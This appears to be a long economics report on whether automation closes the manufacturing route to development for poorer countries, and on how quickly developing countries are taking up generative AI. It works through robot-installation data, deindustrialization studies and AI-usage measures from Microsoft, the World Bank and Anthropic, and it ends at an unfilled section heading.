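India's robot installations have grown by 27% a year since 2020, when they must have been around 3,200. China's grew at the same rate between 2005 and 2010, from 4,500 to 15,000, so India is following China's path some 16 or 17 years later. India would find it harder to match China's growth between 2010 and 2016, when purchases rose by 34% a year, driven by car and electronics industries far larger than India's are now. Samantha Mou of Interact Analysis, a market research firm, expects robot shipments to India to grow by 12.5% a year until 2030, as Demaitre (2026) reports in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. At that rate India would need about 30 years to install as many robots a year as China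 did in 2025.

Low wages explain some of the difference, since labour cost less in India than in China in 2015. At half the Chinese rate, or $1.65 an hour, the robot in the earlier example would not pay for itself even at half price and running three shifts. Indian firms that do buy robots presumably have other reasons too, such as the quality that export customers or foreign owners demand.

Mou says that countries with few robots per worker tend to add them faster than countries with many. Data from 2025 give this convergence hypothesis mixed support at best. Robot markets grew quickly in China, India and Brazil and shrank in Japan and Germany, but Mexico's market also shrank, and the American market grew almost as fast as India's. Mexico shows that being far behind doesn't guarantee growth. It has a fifth of the American robot density, a large car industry and a border with the United States,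 the world's second-biggest robot market, yet its robot purchases have fallen for three years running.

Brazil's growth came entirely from its car industry, which installed almost 2,100 robots, about three times as many as in 2024. The IFR thinks the most likely cause was investment by Chinese carmakers. Brazil's other industries together bought about a tenth fewer robots than the year before. A follower can evidently get its robots from another follower, whose companies build factories there and bring the equipment, suppliers and engineers with them. This is quick, but the know-how may stay inside the foreign companies' plants.

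India installed the sixth-most industrial robots in the world in 2025, behind China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany, so Vietnam and Thailand each installed fewer. Mou expects shipments to Southeast Asia to grow by a little over 8% a year until 2030, which is within the 5–10% that the IFR forecasts for China. If both forecasts are right, the region will do little to close its gap with China. Factories that move from China to Southeast Asia could make shipments grow faster, and electronics plants in particular might bring their robots with them. But rising Chinese wages are one reason factories move, and companies need robots less where labor is cheaper.

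## Does automation close the manufacturing route to higher income?

Automation has narrowed the manufacturing route but hasn't closed it. The share of jobs in factories now peaks at little more than a third of the income at which it peaked in earlier industrializers, and most of the missing jobs are ones that people with little schooling used to take. Robots are only part of the reason, because much of the decline came before they were common, and competition from Chinese factories grew alongside the technology. Some of the poorest countries have added factory jobs since 2010, though mostly in small workshops whose productivity hardly grows.

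### What factories offered

Most countries that caught up did so partly by moving people from farms into factories. According to Rodrik's lecture slides, *Towards a New Growth Model* (2026), this worked because factories could employ large numbers of people with little education, raise productivity by copying foreign methods, and sell abroad. A barber who learns to cut hair twice as fast soon runs out of customers, but a shirt factory that doubles its output can sell the extra shirts abroad at much the same price. Exporting also required less of governments, which could create the right conditions for a few industries while schools and courts improved slowly.

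The point about copying is weaker than it once looked, since Herrendorf and colleagues found no automatic catch-up once they counted informal workshops. The point about jobs has better support. *Premature Deindustrialization through the Lens of Occupations* (Kunst, 2019) compared the pay of people who had not finished primary school in 12 countries. In the earliest year with data, they earned about a third more in manufacturing than in other industries, though some of that gap may reflect higher pay and prices in cities. By the latest year, the gap had shrunk in 10 of the 12 countries.

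### How the curve moved

As a poor country gets richer, manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises, levels off, and then falls as people move into shops, offices and hospitals. Plotted against income, the share forms a hump. In 2015 Dani Rodrik, whose work on factory productivity came up earlier, asked whether the hump had changed. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, used data on 42 rich and poor countries from around 1950 to 2012 and fitted a curve of this form:

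share = country effect + b · ln(y) + c · (ln y)² + population terms + decade effect

Here y is income per head, and a positive b with a negative c produces the hump. The country effect absorbs fixed differences such as geography. The decade effect measures how far the whole curve has moved since the 1950s. After 2000, the curve for manufacturing's share of jobs was 11.7 percentage points lower than in the 1950s. A country that would have had 25% of its workers in factories in the 1950s would have had about 13% after 2000, at the same income and population. Manufacturing's share of real output (output at constant prices) fell by only 3.5 points, because factories were producing more with fewer people.

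Rodrik then let the curve relating manufacturing's share to income differ before and after 1990, and found premature deindustrialization, meaning that the share peaked lower and at a lower income after 1990. Manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at 21.5% before 1990, when income per head was about $12,100 in 1990 dollars, and at 18.9% after 1990, at about $4,400. Its share of real output peaked at 27.9% before 1990 and 24.1% after, and the income at the peak fell from about $49,000 to $22,000.

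The exact incomes are unreliable, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Kunst repeated the exercise with 125 countries and found that the income at the peak fell from $18,700 to $5,000, in 2011 dollars, but a small change to the equation lowered the first figure to $11,000. The peak share in Kunst's data was about 16% in both periods. Both studies therefore find that the peak moved to lower incomes, but only the first finds that the peak share also fell.

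The regions fared very differently. The table gives Rodrik's estimates of how much manufacturing's share changed from the 1950s (the 1960s for Africa) to the years after 2000, holding income and population constant.

| Region | Share of jobs (percentage points) | Share of real output (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
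| Asia | +0.4 (could be chance) | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

Mauritius exports so many manufactured goods that including it changes the African average. Countries where manufactures made up more than 75% of exports generally kept their share of real output, while the others lost about 12 points.

Latin America's factories grew up behind high tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s and shrank once their countries opened to trade. The timing also makes robots an unlikely cause of most of the decline. Of the 13.1-percentage-point fall in manufacturing's share of jobs, 9.6 points had happened by the 1990s, when the region had hardly any robots.

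### How a country can import deindustrialization

In a rich country, better technology can shrink factory employment on its own. If factories learn to make 10% more goods per worker, prices fall, but people want only so many washing machines and might buy just 4% more. The factories then produce more with about 5% fewer workers. This is roughly what happened in rich countries.

A small, poor country is different because its factories can sell as much as they like at the world price. In Rodrik's model, better technology in its own factories makes them more competitive, so they hire more people. Manufacturing's share of jobs rises or falls with the sign of

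p + m − n

where m is productivity growth in the country's factories, n is productivity growth in the rest of its economy, and p is the change in the world price of manufactures relative to everything else. Suppose m is 3% a year and n is 1%, but automation in rich countries pushes the relative price down by 2.5% a year. The sum is −0.5%, so factories lose workers to other industries even though they are improving faster. If they start with 15% of all workers, and a 1% increase in workers raises output by two-thirds of 1% in both parts of the economy, they lose about 0.2 percentage points a year, or nearly four points in twenty years. Rodrik calls this "importing" deindustrialization.

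The model treats all progress in factories as a general rise in productivity. Automating workers' tasks is a different kind of progress, and it can reduce factory jobs even in a country that can sell everything it makes. Follower economies may therefore lose jobs to their own automation as well as to falling world prices.

Falling prices are also a poor explanation for Latin America's manufacturing losses, the largest of any region. Rodrik found that the relative price of manufactures fell less there than elsewhere and stayed roughly flat in Mexico. Competition from cheap imports after tariffs came down probably hurt the region's manufacturers more than automation abroad did.

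### Which jobs went, and whether China took them

Kunst used censuses and household surveys from 1960 to 2014 to find out which factory jobs had disappeared, splitting the workers into five occupations. For each occupation, the table gives its highest share of a country's workers on the fitted curves and the proportion of its workers who earn a wage rather than work for themselves or their families.

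| Occupation in manufacturing | Highest share up to 1990 | Highest share after 1990 | Working for a wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 6.9% | 3.9% | 84% |
| Labourers and similar | 3.4% | 1.6% | 84% |
| Clerks | 2.0% | 1.3% | 93% |
| Craft workers | 7.7% | 7.5% | 62% |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 4.7% | 5.3% | 77% |

Before 1990, the curves for operators, labourers and clerks were still rising at the highest incomes in the data. After 1990, they peaked at incomes between $5,800 and $10,400. Only 57% of workers outside manufacturing worked for a wage, so the missing manufacturing jobs were among the most formal ones open to people with little schooling. These jobs also involve many routine tasks that computers and digitally controlled machines can do.

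Kunst found no such loss in poorer countries. Countries with incomes below about $9,000 had more factory workers after 1990 than countries at the same income had before. Factory production seems to have reached them earlier and replaced some of the artisans' workshops, while middle-income countries were already adopting machines that need fewer people.

Nobuya Haraguchi and co-authors, whom Kunst quotes, argued more hopefully in 2017 that China's entry into world markets accounted for the whole problem, and that other countries would get their chance when China moved on to more advanced industries. Kunst replied that if China had taken the work, the losses would not be concentrated in the occupations that are easiest to automate. But competition from China could produce the same pattern. China specialized in assembly, which employs machine operators and labourers, while many craft workers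 elsewhere make goods for local customers and face less foreign competition. Both explanations are probably partly true.

According to Rodrik's slides, China's manufacturing workforce has shrunk by 31 million since 2011, and he doesn't expect those jobs to move elsewhere. Some evidently have, since Vietnam and Cambodia gained factory workers over part of this period. Rodrik (2026) estimates in a newspaper column that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers have jobs that neither require a university education nor face international competition, such as subsistence farming and street vending. Even if all 31 million Chinese jobs had moved to poorer countries, they would have employed only about 2% of these people.

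### More factory workers since 2010

Rodrik's data stop in the early 2010s. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues built a new dataset covering 51 countries from 1990 to 2018 for *A manufacturing renaissance* (2021) and found that the decline had reversed in two regions.

| Region | Share of jobs, 1990 | 2010 | 2018 | Share of real output, 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Asia | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.4% | 18.1% | 18.5% |
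| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| Latin America | 14.1% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 17.1% | 15.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| Advanced Asia | 26.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

The African result depends heavily on the data. Excluding Mauritius and adjusting for income and population, Kruse and colleagues estimate that manufacturing's share of jobs was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. When they used only the African countries in Rodrik's sample, the rise shrank to 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. With the older employment figures, the share fell by 0.5 points, and when they also used Rodrik's income and population data, it fell by 1.8 points. The disagreement is therefore partly about which countries to include and partly about how many people work in African workshops.

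Ethiopia shows how uncertain that number is. Factory employment there grew by 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013 according to national labour force surveys, but by 14.6% a year between 2006 and 2014 according to surveys of small-scale industry. Kruse and colleagues mostly relied on the industry surveys. That seems reasonable because national surveys easily miss new workshops, but it makes the African revival look stronger.

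Even if the jobs are real, they differ from the ones that made East Asia rich. In the 12 African countries with suitable data, the share of workers in small unregistered firms rose by 1.1 percentage points, while the share in registered firms fell by 0.4. The registered firms produced more with fewer people, and the small ones took on workers without becoming much more productive. Across African manufacturing, output per worker grew by only 0.1% a year in the 2010s. Kruse and colleagues think the small firms were mostly making cheap goods for local customers.

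Rodrik reports a similar pattern in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, India and even Vietnam, where manufacturing jobs and productivity now move in opposite directions. They rose together in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Asia's record is still better than Africa's. Developing Asia kept its share of real output while adding jobs, and in Vietnam much of the growth was in registered firms.

### When the robots are in another country

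An economy with few robots can still lose work to robots elsewhere if companies reshore, meaning they bring production back from low-wage countries. Adidas became the standard example. In the late 2010s it opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States with about 160 workers each, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical Asian factory. It closed both by 2020 and passed the technology to suppliers in Asia. Individual cases can point either way, so economists have looked for effects across whole countries.

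The most detailed work is on Mexico, which sells most of its exports to the United States. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) divides the country into 1,805 local labour markets and estimates how many robots in the United States competed with the workers in each between 1990 and 2015. For example, if American carmakers add 50,000 robots and car imports from Mexico equal 4% of American car output, Faber counts 2,000 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. If 100,000 people in Mexico make cars for export, that is 20 robots per 1,000 of them, and a town with 5% of its workers in this industry faces one foreign robot per 1,000 workers in the town.

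One more such robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of working-age people with a job by about 0.6 percentage points. The average place lost 0.43 points over 25 years, which Faber scales up to about 270,000 jobs nationwide. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, and machine operators with little education lost most. Faber found no detectable effect before 2000. He controlled for Chinese competition, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the spread of computers, and used robots in other countries to predict American robot use, much as Giuntella and colleagues did for China.

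The evidence of local losses looks strong, but the national total is less certain. Like the Chinese study, this one compares places with each other, so it can miss jobs that open elsewhere. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) also studied Mexico, using export records from 2004 to 2014. It found that one more American robot per 1,000 workers, about twice the actual increase, reduced growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. It found no overall effect on wage employment, though some areas lost manufacturing jobs and others gained them.

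Colombia had only 124 robots in 2016, so there is no need to separate the effects of foreign robots from those of domestic ones. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records to follow formal workers in Colombia from 2011 to 2016. In places and industries more exposed to American robots, firms dismissed more people and hired fewer. Each new robot in the United States was associated with the loss of roughly one formal job in Colombia, for a total of 63,000 to 100,000 jobs. The losses were larger in places that had exported more to the United States, which supports the idea that trade was the cause.

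One Colombian job per American robot still seems a lot, since Colombia sells far less to the United States than Mexico does. Faber scaled down the number of American robots according to how much each industry imports from the country being studied, but Kugler and colleagues did not, so their exposure measure could also reflect other problems in the same industries. Some of the people who lost formal jobs probably also found informal ones, which the records don't cover. *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025) later found that exposed workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided losing earnings, while those who had to change industry or place lost the most.

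Other researchers find that robots in rich countries increase trade with poor ones. Comparing countries and industries, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, found that rich-country industries with more robots imported more from poorer countries in the same industry, and increased their exports to those countries even more. Stapleton and Webb (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and used patents to work out when robots became able to do particular tasks. Firms that adopted robots grew, imported more from lower-income countries and opened more affiliates there.

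When a company adopts robots, its foreign suppliers can gain sales because the company produces more, but they can also lose work to the robots. Suppose a carmaker uses robots to cut its costs and sells 20% more cars. If it still bought the same parts for each car, its foreign suppliers would also sell 20% more. But if robots take over a third of the suppliers' work, their sales fall by 20% (1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8). In this example, the suppliers' sales rise only if robots take over less than a sixth of their work.

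Mexican factories have specialized in assembling American parts into finished goods, which is the sort of work robots can take over. This may be why Artuc and colleagues found no rise in imports from developing countries when they looked at the United States alone. It also matters whether a firm moved work abroad before adopting robots. A Spanish firm that has never bought from abroad may start to do so once robots help it grow, while an American firm that moved its assembly to Mexico decades ago has work it can bring home. These explanations don't account for every result. Ripani, in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, reports that American robots reduced jobs and pay in Colombia and Brazil but that employment in Mexico rose, the opposite of Faber's result.

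More trade also doesn't guarantee more jobs in the poorer country, because a parts supplier may meet the extra demand with machines. Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of robots in Latin America*, found that unemployment and informal work rose in the districts of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico most exposed to robots installed in those countries. Workers can still gain as consumers, because robots make imported goods cheaper. In simulations by Artuc and colleagues, robots in rich countries may raise wages and welfare in poor ones in the long run.

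### Growing through services instead

Rodrik, who wrote a column called "The Manufacturing Imperative" fifteen years ago, now thinks that most poor countries can no longer follow the East Asian model. Competing with China takes skills, technology and infrastructure that poor countries lack because they are poor, so factories that succeed in exporting tend to become enclaves with few workers. His main example is Mexico, whose manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined NAFTA in 1994, while economy-wide productivity has declined.

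Rodrik proposes instead to raise productivity in services that employ many people and mostly serve local customers, such as shops, restaurants, care and transport. He favours modest, practical measures, such as a ride-hailing programme that recruited drivers in the Indian state of Haryana, a scheme that shortened the supply chain for street vendors in Bogotá, and software that has helped community health workers in India. He also hopes that AI can give workers without much training some of the skills of experienced ones.

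The best evidence for this strategy comes from India. The economists Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti found that productivity gains in consumer services, such as retail and hospitality, drove much of the country's growth, and more of it than software exports did. Herrendorf and colleagues also found that by 2018 market services offered poor countries a larger gain than manufacturing when workers left farming.

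Services that sell only to local people can't grow faster than those people's incomes allow, as Rodrik himself noted in 2015. If restaurants serve 10% more meals per worker and customers buy only 4% more, restaurants need fewer workers, which is the same arithmetic he applied to rich-country factories. He answers that a growing middle class spends more on better services, whose workers then earn more. That can work, but something has to raise incomes first. In parts of Africa, he noted in 2015, capital inflows and commodity booms had provided the initial income, and these can stop suddenly. A country also needs foreign currency to buy fuel, medicines and machines, and services sold only to local people don't earn any.

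Amodio, Poschke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Industrial Development*, a review of recent research, that manufacturing still matters for productivity and exports, even though it will create fewer jobs than it used to. They also recommend concentrating on services that firms can sell abroad or run on a large scale, such as logistics, finance and business services. These raise productivity more than other services do, but many need educated workers, who are scarce in poor countries.

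The two views can be combined. Rodrik is right that factories can't employ most of the 1.5 billion people he is concerned about, and he accepts that his strategy means slower growth. Amodio and colleagues are right that a country needs something to sell abroad. But few if any countries have become rich mainly by improving services for their own people, so it remains unproven that services can replace manufacturing as the source of rapid catch-up.

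### What is still a forecast

The curve has already shifted towards lower incomes, and several datasets confirm it. The claim that poor countries can no longer industrialize is a forecast, and the gains in Vietnam and Cambodia are evidence against its strongest form. Rodrik also suggests that a smaller industrial workforce weakens unions, and with them democracy, but he calls this a hypothesis.

The estimates of jobs lost to foreign robots cover only robots in the United States, and none extends past 2016. Most new robots now go to China, including nearly all of those for textiles and clothing, the industries that poor countries usually enter first. Cheap Chinese robots could keep clothing orders in China even as wages there rise, or they could lower the price of the cloth and components that factories in Bangladesh buy from China. No study here has measured which effect is larger.

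The earlier break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how long low wages can protect a follower. If the robot in that example became three-quarters cheaper to buy, it would pay for itself in a factory running three shifts once labour cost more than about $1.67 an hour, roughly the figure assumed for India. But even a free robot would cost $1.26 an hour to run. Countries with labour costs below that would keep their advantage in work that people do as well as machines, unless robots also became much cheaper to maintain and power.

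## How quickly are people in follower countries taking up AI?

People in follower economies started using AI chatbots within months of people in rich countries, but a much smaller share of them do so. About one in six working-age people in developing countries now uses generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request), compared with nearly three in ten in rich countries. Both shares are growing at about the same percentage rate, so the gap in percentage points keeps widening.

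### A wider gap at the same ratio

The most complete figures come from Microsoft, which observes activity on its own platforms, mainly Windows computers. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts as a user anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, whether they asked a chatbot one question or worked with it all day. Microsoft then scales up what it observes using each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. In countries where most people go online by phone, it observes few users directly, so its estimates depend mainly on these adjustments.

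The newest edition came out on 21 September 2026 and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports its regional figures. Here, the Global North means wealthy industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and the Global South means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America.

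| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In May, Microsoft wrote that AI use was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points, since use rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to its starting level, use grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the following quarter, it grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2% against 4.7% in the North.

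When the share of people using AI grows by the same percentage in two groups, the ratio between them stays the same but the percentage-point gap widens. Neither measure shows whether the South is falling behind, because new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, with use growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. If the South were following the North's curve a few years later, the percentage-point gap would widen for a while and eventually close.

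The ratio of the North's usage rate to the South's, however, should already be shrinking. On the standard logistic curve, the odds of being a user (users divided by non-users) grow at the same steady rate in both groups. In the first half of 2025 the odds were 0.297 in the North and 0.151 in the South, a ratio of 1.97. If that odds ratio had held and everyone were eventually going to use AI, the South's usage rate would have reached 17.0% by the time the North's reached 28.8%, but it reached 16.2%.

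That shortfall is small enough to be measurement error. Microsoft also switched from half-yearly to quarterly periods, and a shorter period counts fewer occasional users. But the figures show no sign that the South is catching up. It would need about four and a half years to reach the North's present level if it kept adding percentage points at the past year's pace, or about three if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

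Adoption also varies widely between countries within the two groups. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate in the world, at 73.3% of working-age people, followed by Singapore at 64.3%, while Thailand is at 13.4%. The United States ranks only 21st, at 33.0%, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), so it is evidently a follower in using AI even though its companies make most of the leading models.

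### Half of the traffic, a fifth of the rate

By April 2025, about 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026. Middle-income countries had nonetheless supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. These figures cover only ChatGPT, not other AI tools.

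These figures are compatible because middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, while high-income countries have about a sixth. If each group supplies roughly half of the traffic, the average person in a high-income country generates about 4.5 times as much as the average person in a middle-income country.

The World Bank's gap is much larger than Microsoft's, even though it leaves out everyone who is offline. China explains some of the difference. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and about half of the people in the upper-middle-income group live there. According to The Decoder, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China. If the World Bank included Chinese internet users when it calculated the 5.8% rate, the rate in the rest of the group could be nearly twice as high. The gap would still be large without China, because the rate was even lower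 in the lower-middle-income group, which doesn't include China. Microsoft's estimate counts every generative AI product, which raises the measured rate in countries where people favour other chatbots.

### What "the fastest-spreading technology" means

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history because more than 1.2 billion people used it in less than three years. The World Bank similarly contrasts ChatGPT with earlier technologies, which had lags of 80, 40 and 20 years.

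Those lags and a share of traffic measure different things. A country has one adoption lag per technology, however many people go on to use it. Its traffic share is its part of all visits worldwide at a given time, which depends on the country's size, how often its people visit, and how many visits come from other countries.

Suppose a country with 100 million people and another with 10 million both get a chatbot on the same day, and two million people in each use it equally often. The two countries have the same lag and the same traffic, but 2% of people use the chatbot in the large country and 20% in the small one. If half of the small country's users then stopped using it, the large country's share of the traffic would rise from a half to two-thirds with no new users.

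ChatGPT reached most of the world with almost no lag, since anyone with a browser could sign up in a country where OpenAI offered it. By this measure, the claim of record speed holds. But ChatGPT relied on networks and devices that countries had spent decades acquiring, much as M-Pesa relied on phones that Kenyans already had. AI could reach poorer countries at once partly because they had already spent years waiting for the internet.

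AI's arrival in a country is weak evidence of how widely people there will use it. Comin and Mestieri found that the delays before new technologies reached follower countries had been shrinking for two centuries, while differences in how much countries used them grew. AI has continued the first trend. Three years is too short to tell whether it will continue the second, but a steady ratio is not a good sign.

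### What people use it for

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index of how much each country uses it. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored 7.0, the United States 3.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India had the second-highest total use of any country despite its low score.

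Across countries, 1% higher income per head went with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per head would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7). This is a pattern across countries at one time, so a country that doubles its income won't necessarily follow it.

| Measure | What it counts | Gap between richer and poorer countries | Main weakness |
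|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Working-age people who used any generative AI in the period | 1.8 times | Infers most phone use |
| World Bank | Internet users who use ChatGPT | 4 to 5 times for middle-income countries, about 35 for low-income | Leaves out other chatbots |
| Anthropic | Amount of Claude use per working-age person | 5 times, for a tenfold difference in income | Covers one company's customers, many of them programmers |

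The gap is smallest on the measure that counts people as users after a single use. This fits the older pattern of technologies arriving early but being used lightly, though the three measures also cover different products and groups of countries.

Countries also differ in how people use AI. Programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, against about a third worldwide. In countries that use Claude more, people use it for a wider range of subjects, including education, science and office work. People in countries with low use were more likely than those in countries with high use to hand over a whole task instead of working through it with the model, even when Anthropic compared similar tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that coursework made up a larger share of use in poorer countries and personal matters a larger share in richer ones.

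A likely reason is that the first people to take up Claude in a poor country are its programmers and students, who have computers, good connections and often know English. As use spreads, the mix of uses should become more like that in rich countries. The heavy use for coursework matters because AI might help build the skills that follower countries lack, and Imam and Temple thought those skills would decide who gains from AI. But a student can use a chatbot to understand an essay question or to avoid writing the essay, and a count of conversations doesn't show which is more common.

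### Counting China

China is the largest gap in the data for all of these measures. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots there, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft lists Iran and Russia among the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, but the limited coverage makes their places on the list somewhat doubtful.

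Surveys avoid the problem by asking people directly. CNNIC, China's official internet registry, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. That is about 43% of the population, including children and the elderly. It would put China far above the United States, where Microsoft's figure at the time was 28.3%.

Survey figures for AI use can't be fairly compared with Microsoft's, because surveys give much higher numbers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2025 and found that about 55% used generative AI. In surveys, China was somewhat behind the United States, but by less than its income would predict. The Chinese survey was run by CNNIC, a government body, and the government wants AI to spread, but telephone surveys of this kind have been CNNIC's standard method for years.

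China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so an undercount there could distort the whole comparison. Suppose Microsoft's figure for China is close to the South's average, which was 14.1% in late 2025. If Microsoft's method finds about half as many users in China as a survey does, as it does in the United States, China's share on Microsoft's scale should be about 22%. The South's average would then be about 16%, and the North's would be about 1.55 times as high, not 1.75 times. This rough correction assumes that the two methods differ by the same factor in both countries. It would narrow the gap but not close it.

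Other surveys reverse the ranking. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 72% of employees in emerging economies, including China and India, reported using AI regularly at work, compared with 49% in advanced economies. Such surveys mostly reach people with an internet connection and a formal job, a group that includes most workers in Germany but only a small and unusually educated minority in Nigeria. The result suggests that office workers in Lagos or Mumbai adopt AI at least as readily as those in Frankfurt, and that the gap between countries exists largely because few people in emerging economies have both an internet connection and a formal job.

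### Electricity, internet and income

Microsoft blames the gap on limited access to reliable electricity, the internet and digital skills. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap each could explain.

| Share of people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| With internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
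| Using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Access to electricity can't explain much of the North-South gap in AI use by itself, since nearly nine in ten people in the South have it, though that figure doesn't show how often the power fails. Internet access matters more and is associated with about half of the gap in proportional terms. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3. Dividing by people with basic digital skills gives 39% and 32%, a ratio of 1.2.

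These divisions probably make the internet look more important than it is. Microsoft uses internet access to calculate the number of AI users, which builds part of the connection into the data. The World Bank's numbers cover only people who are online and still show a fivefold gap. The quality of internet access also varies from place to place. Someone who buys a few megabytes at a time for an old phone counts as an internet user, but is unlikely to use them for long conversations with a chatbot.

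The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds data, management and institutions to the three obstacles that Microsoft names. These matter more for turning use into output than for getting people to try a chatbot. The World Bank recommends that developing countries favor what it calls small AI (affordable tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages) over building frontier models.

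Income predicts AI use best among poorer countries. In the AI Diffusion Report, the gap in use becomes sharper below about $20,000 of output per head. Above that level other things matter more. For example, Spain, at 45.1%, is far ahead of the richer United States. Price is one obvious reason income matters. A typical subscription costs $20 a month, more than a third of the average income in Malawi, so hardly anyone there can pay for one. Most people in poor countries have to rely on free versions. The Decoder reports that people in Africa use DeepSeek, which is free, two to four times as much as people elsewhere do.

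### Does better language ability bring in users?

South Korea is the best-known case. The share of its working-age people using generative AI rose from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, which moved the country from 25th place to 12th. Microsoft links much of the rise to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. South Korea already had the other conditions for uptake, including high incomes, fast connections and an educated population, so better Korean could increase use at once.

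Several things changed in South Korea at the same time, though. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft* also credits national policy and popular consumer features, and AI use there had been growing quickly since late 2024, well before GPT-5 came out. Digital Today, a Korean news site, lists infrastructure, national strategies and consumers' openness to AI among the reasons for growth across Asia.

Japan's timing fits the language explanation less well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English in March 2023. By August 2024 GPT-4o scored 80% and 89%, so the gap had already roughly halved. Yet Japan ranked only 56th worldwide in AI use in the first half of 2025. Use rose later, by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 against 1.5 worldwide, and IT之家 reports a further increase from 22.5% to 24.7%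 in the second quarter. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Perhaps people notice only when a model becomes fluent enough for everyday work, or perhaps news of a better product takes a year to spread. Japanese government policies on AI also took effect in the same period.

The wider evidence for the effect of language is weak. Microsoft shows that models have improved on a version of the test in 14 languages other than English. Of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest, only South Korea, Japan and El Salvador mainly speak one of these languages. The test doesn't cover the main languages of Thailand, Mongolia, Laos, Turkey and Kazakhstan, which are also among the fifteen. It does cover Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but no country where people mainly speak one of these made the list. Models have surely improved in Thai as well, so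 this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of language, but it does show that gains on the benchmark don't predict where use will grow.

Better evidence that language limits AI use comes from countries whose languages have little online text for models to learn from. Microsoft found that people in Malawi and Laos used AI less than their countries' income and internet access would predict. Use in Laos has since grown 31% in less than a year, one of the fastest increases, though from a low base.

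Language probably works like the other obstacles in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where the terms are multiplied together. Removing the language barrier brings in many new users in a country that has everything else, like South Korea, but few in one where most people are offline. Speech could change this, because a model that understands spoken Chichewa would be useful both to Malawians who can't read English and to those who can't read at all, though they would still need a phone, a signal and money for data.

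## Does AI use turn into higher output in poorer countries?

AI has made some firms and workers in poorer countries more productive, but there is little evidence so far that it has raised national output. Open-ended tools such as chatbots have mostly helped firms that were already well run, while narrower tools have also helped people with less skill or experience. In most estimates, rich countries gain more than poor ones over the next decade, mainly because their firms use AI more.

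### What firms use AI for

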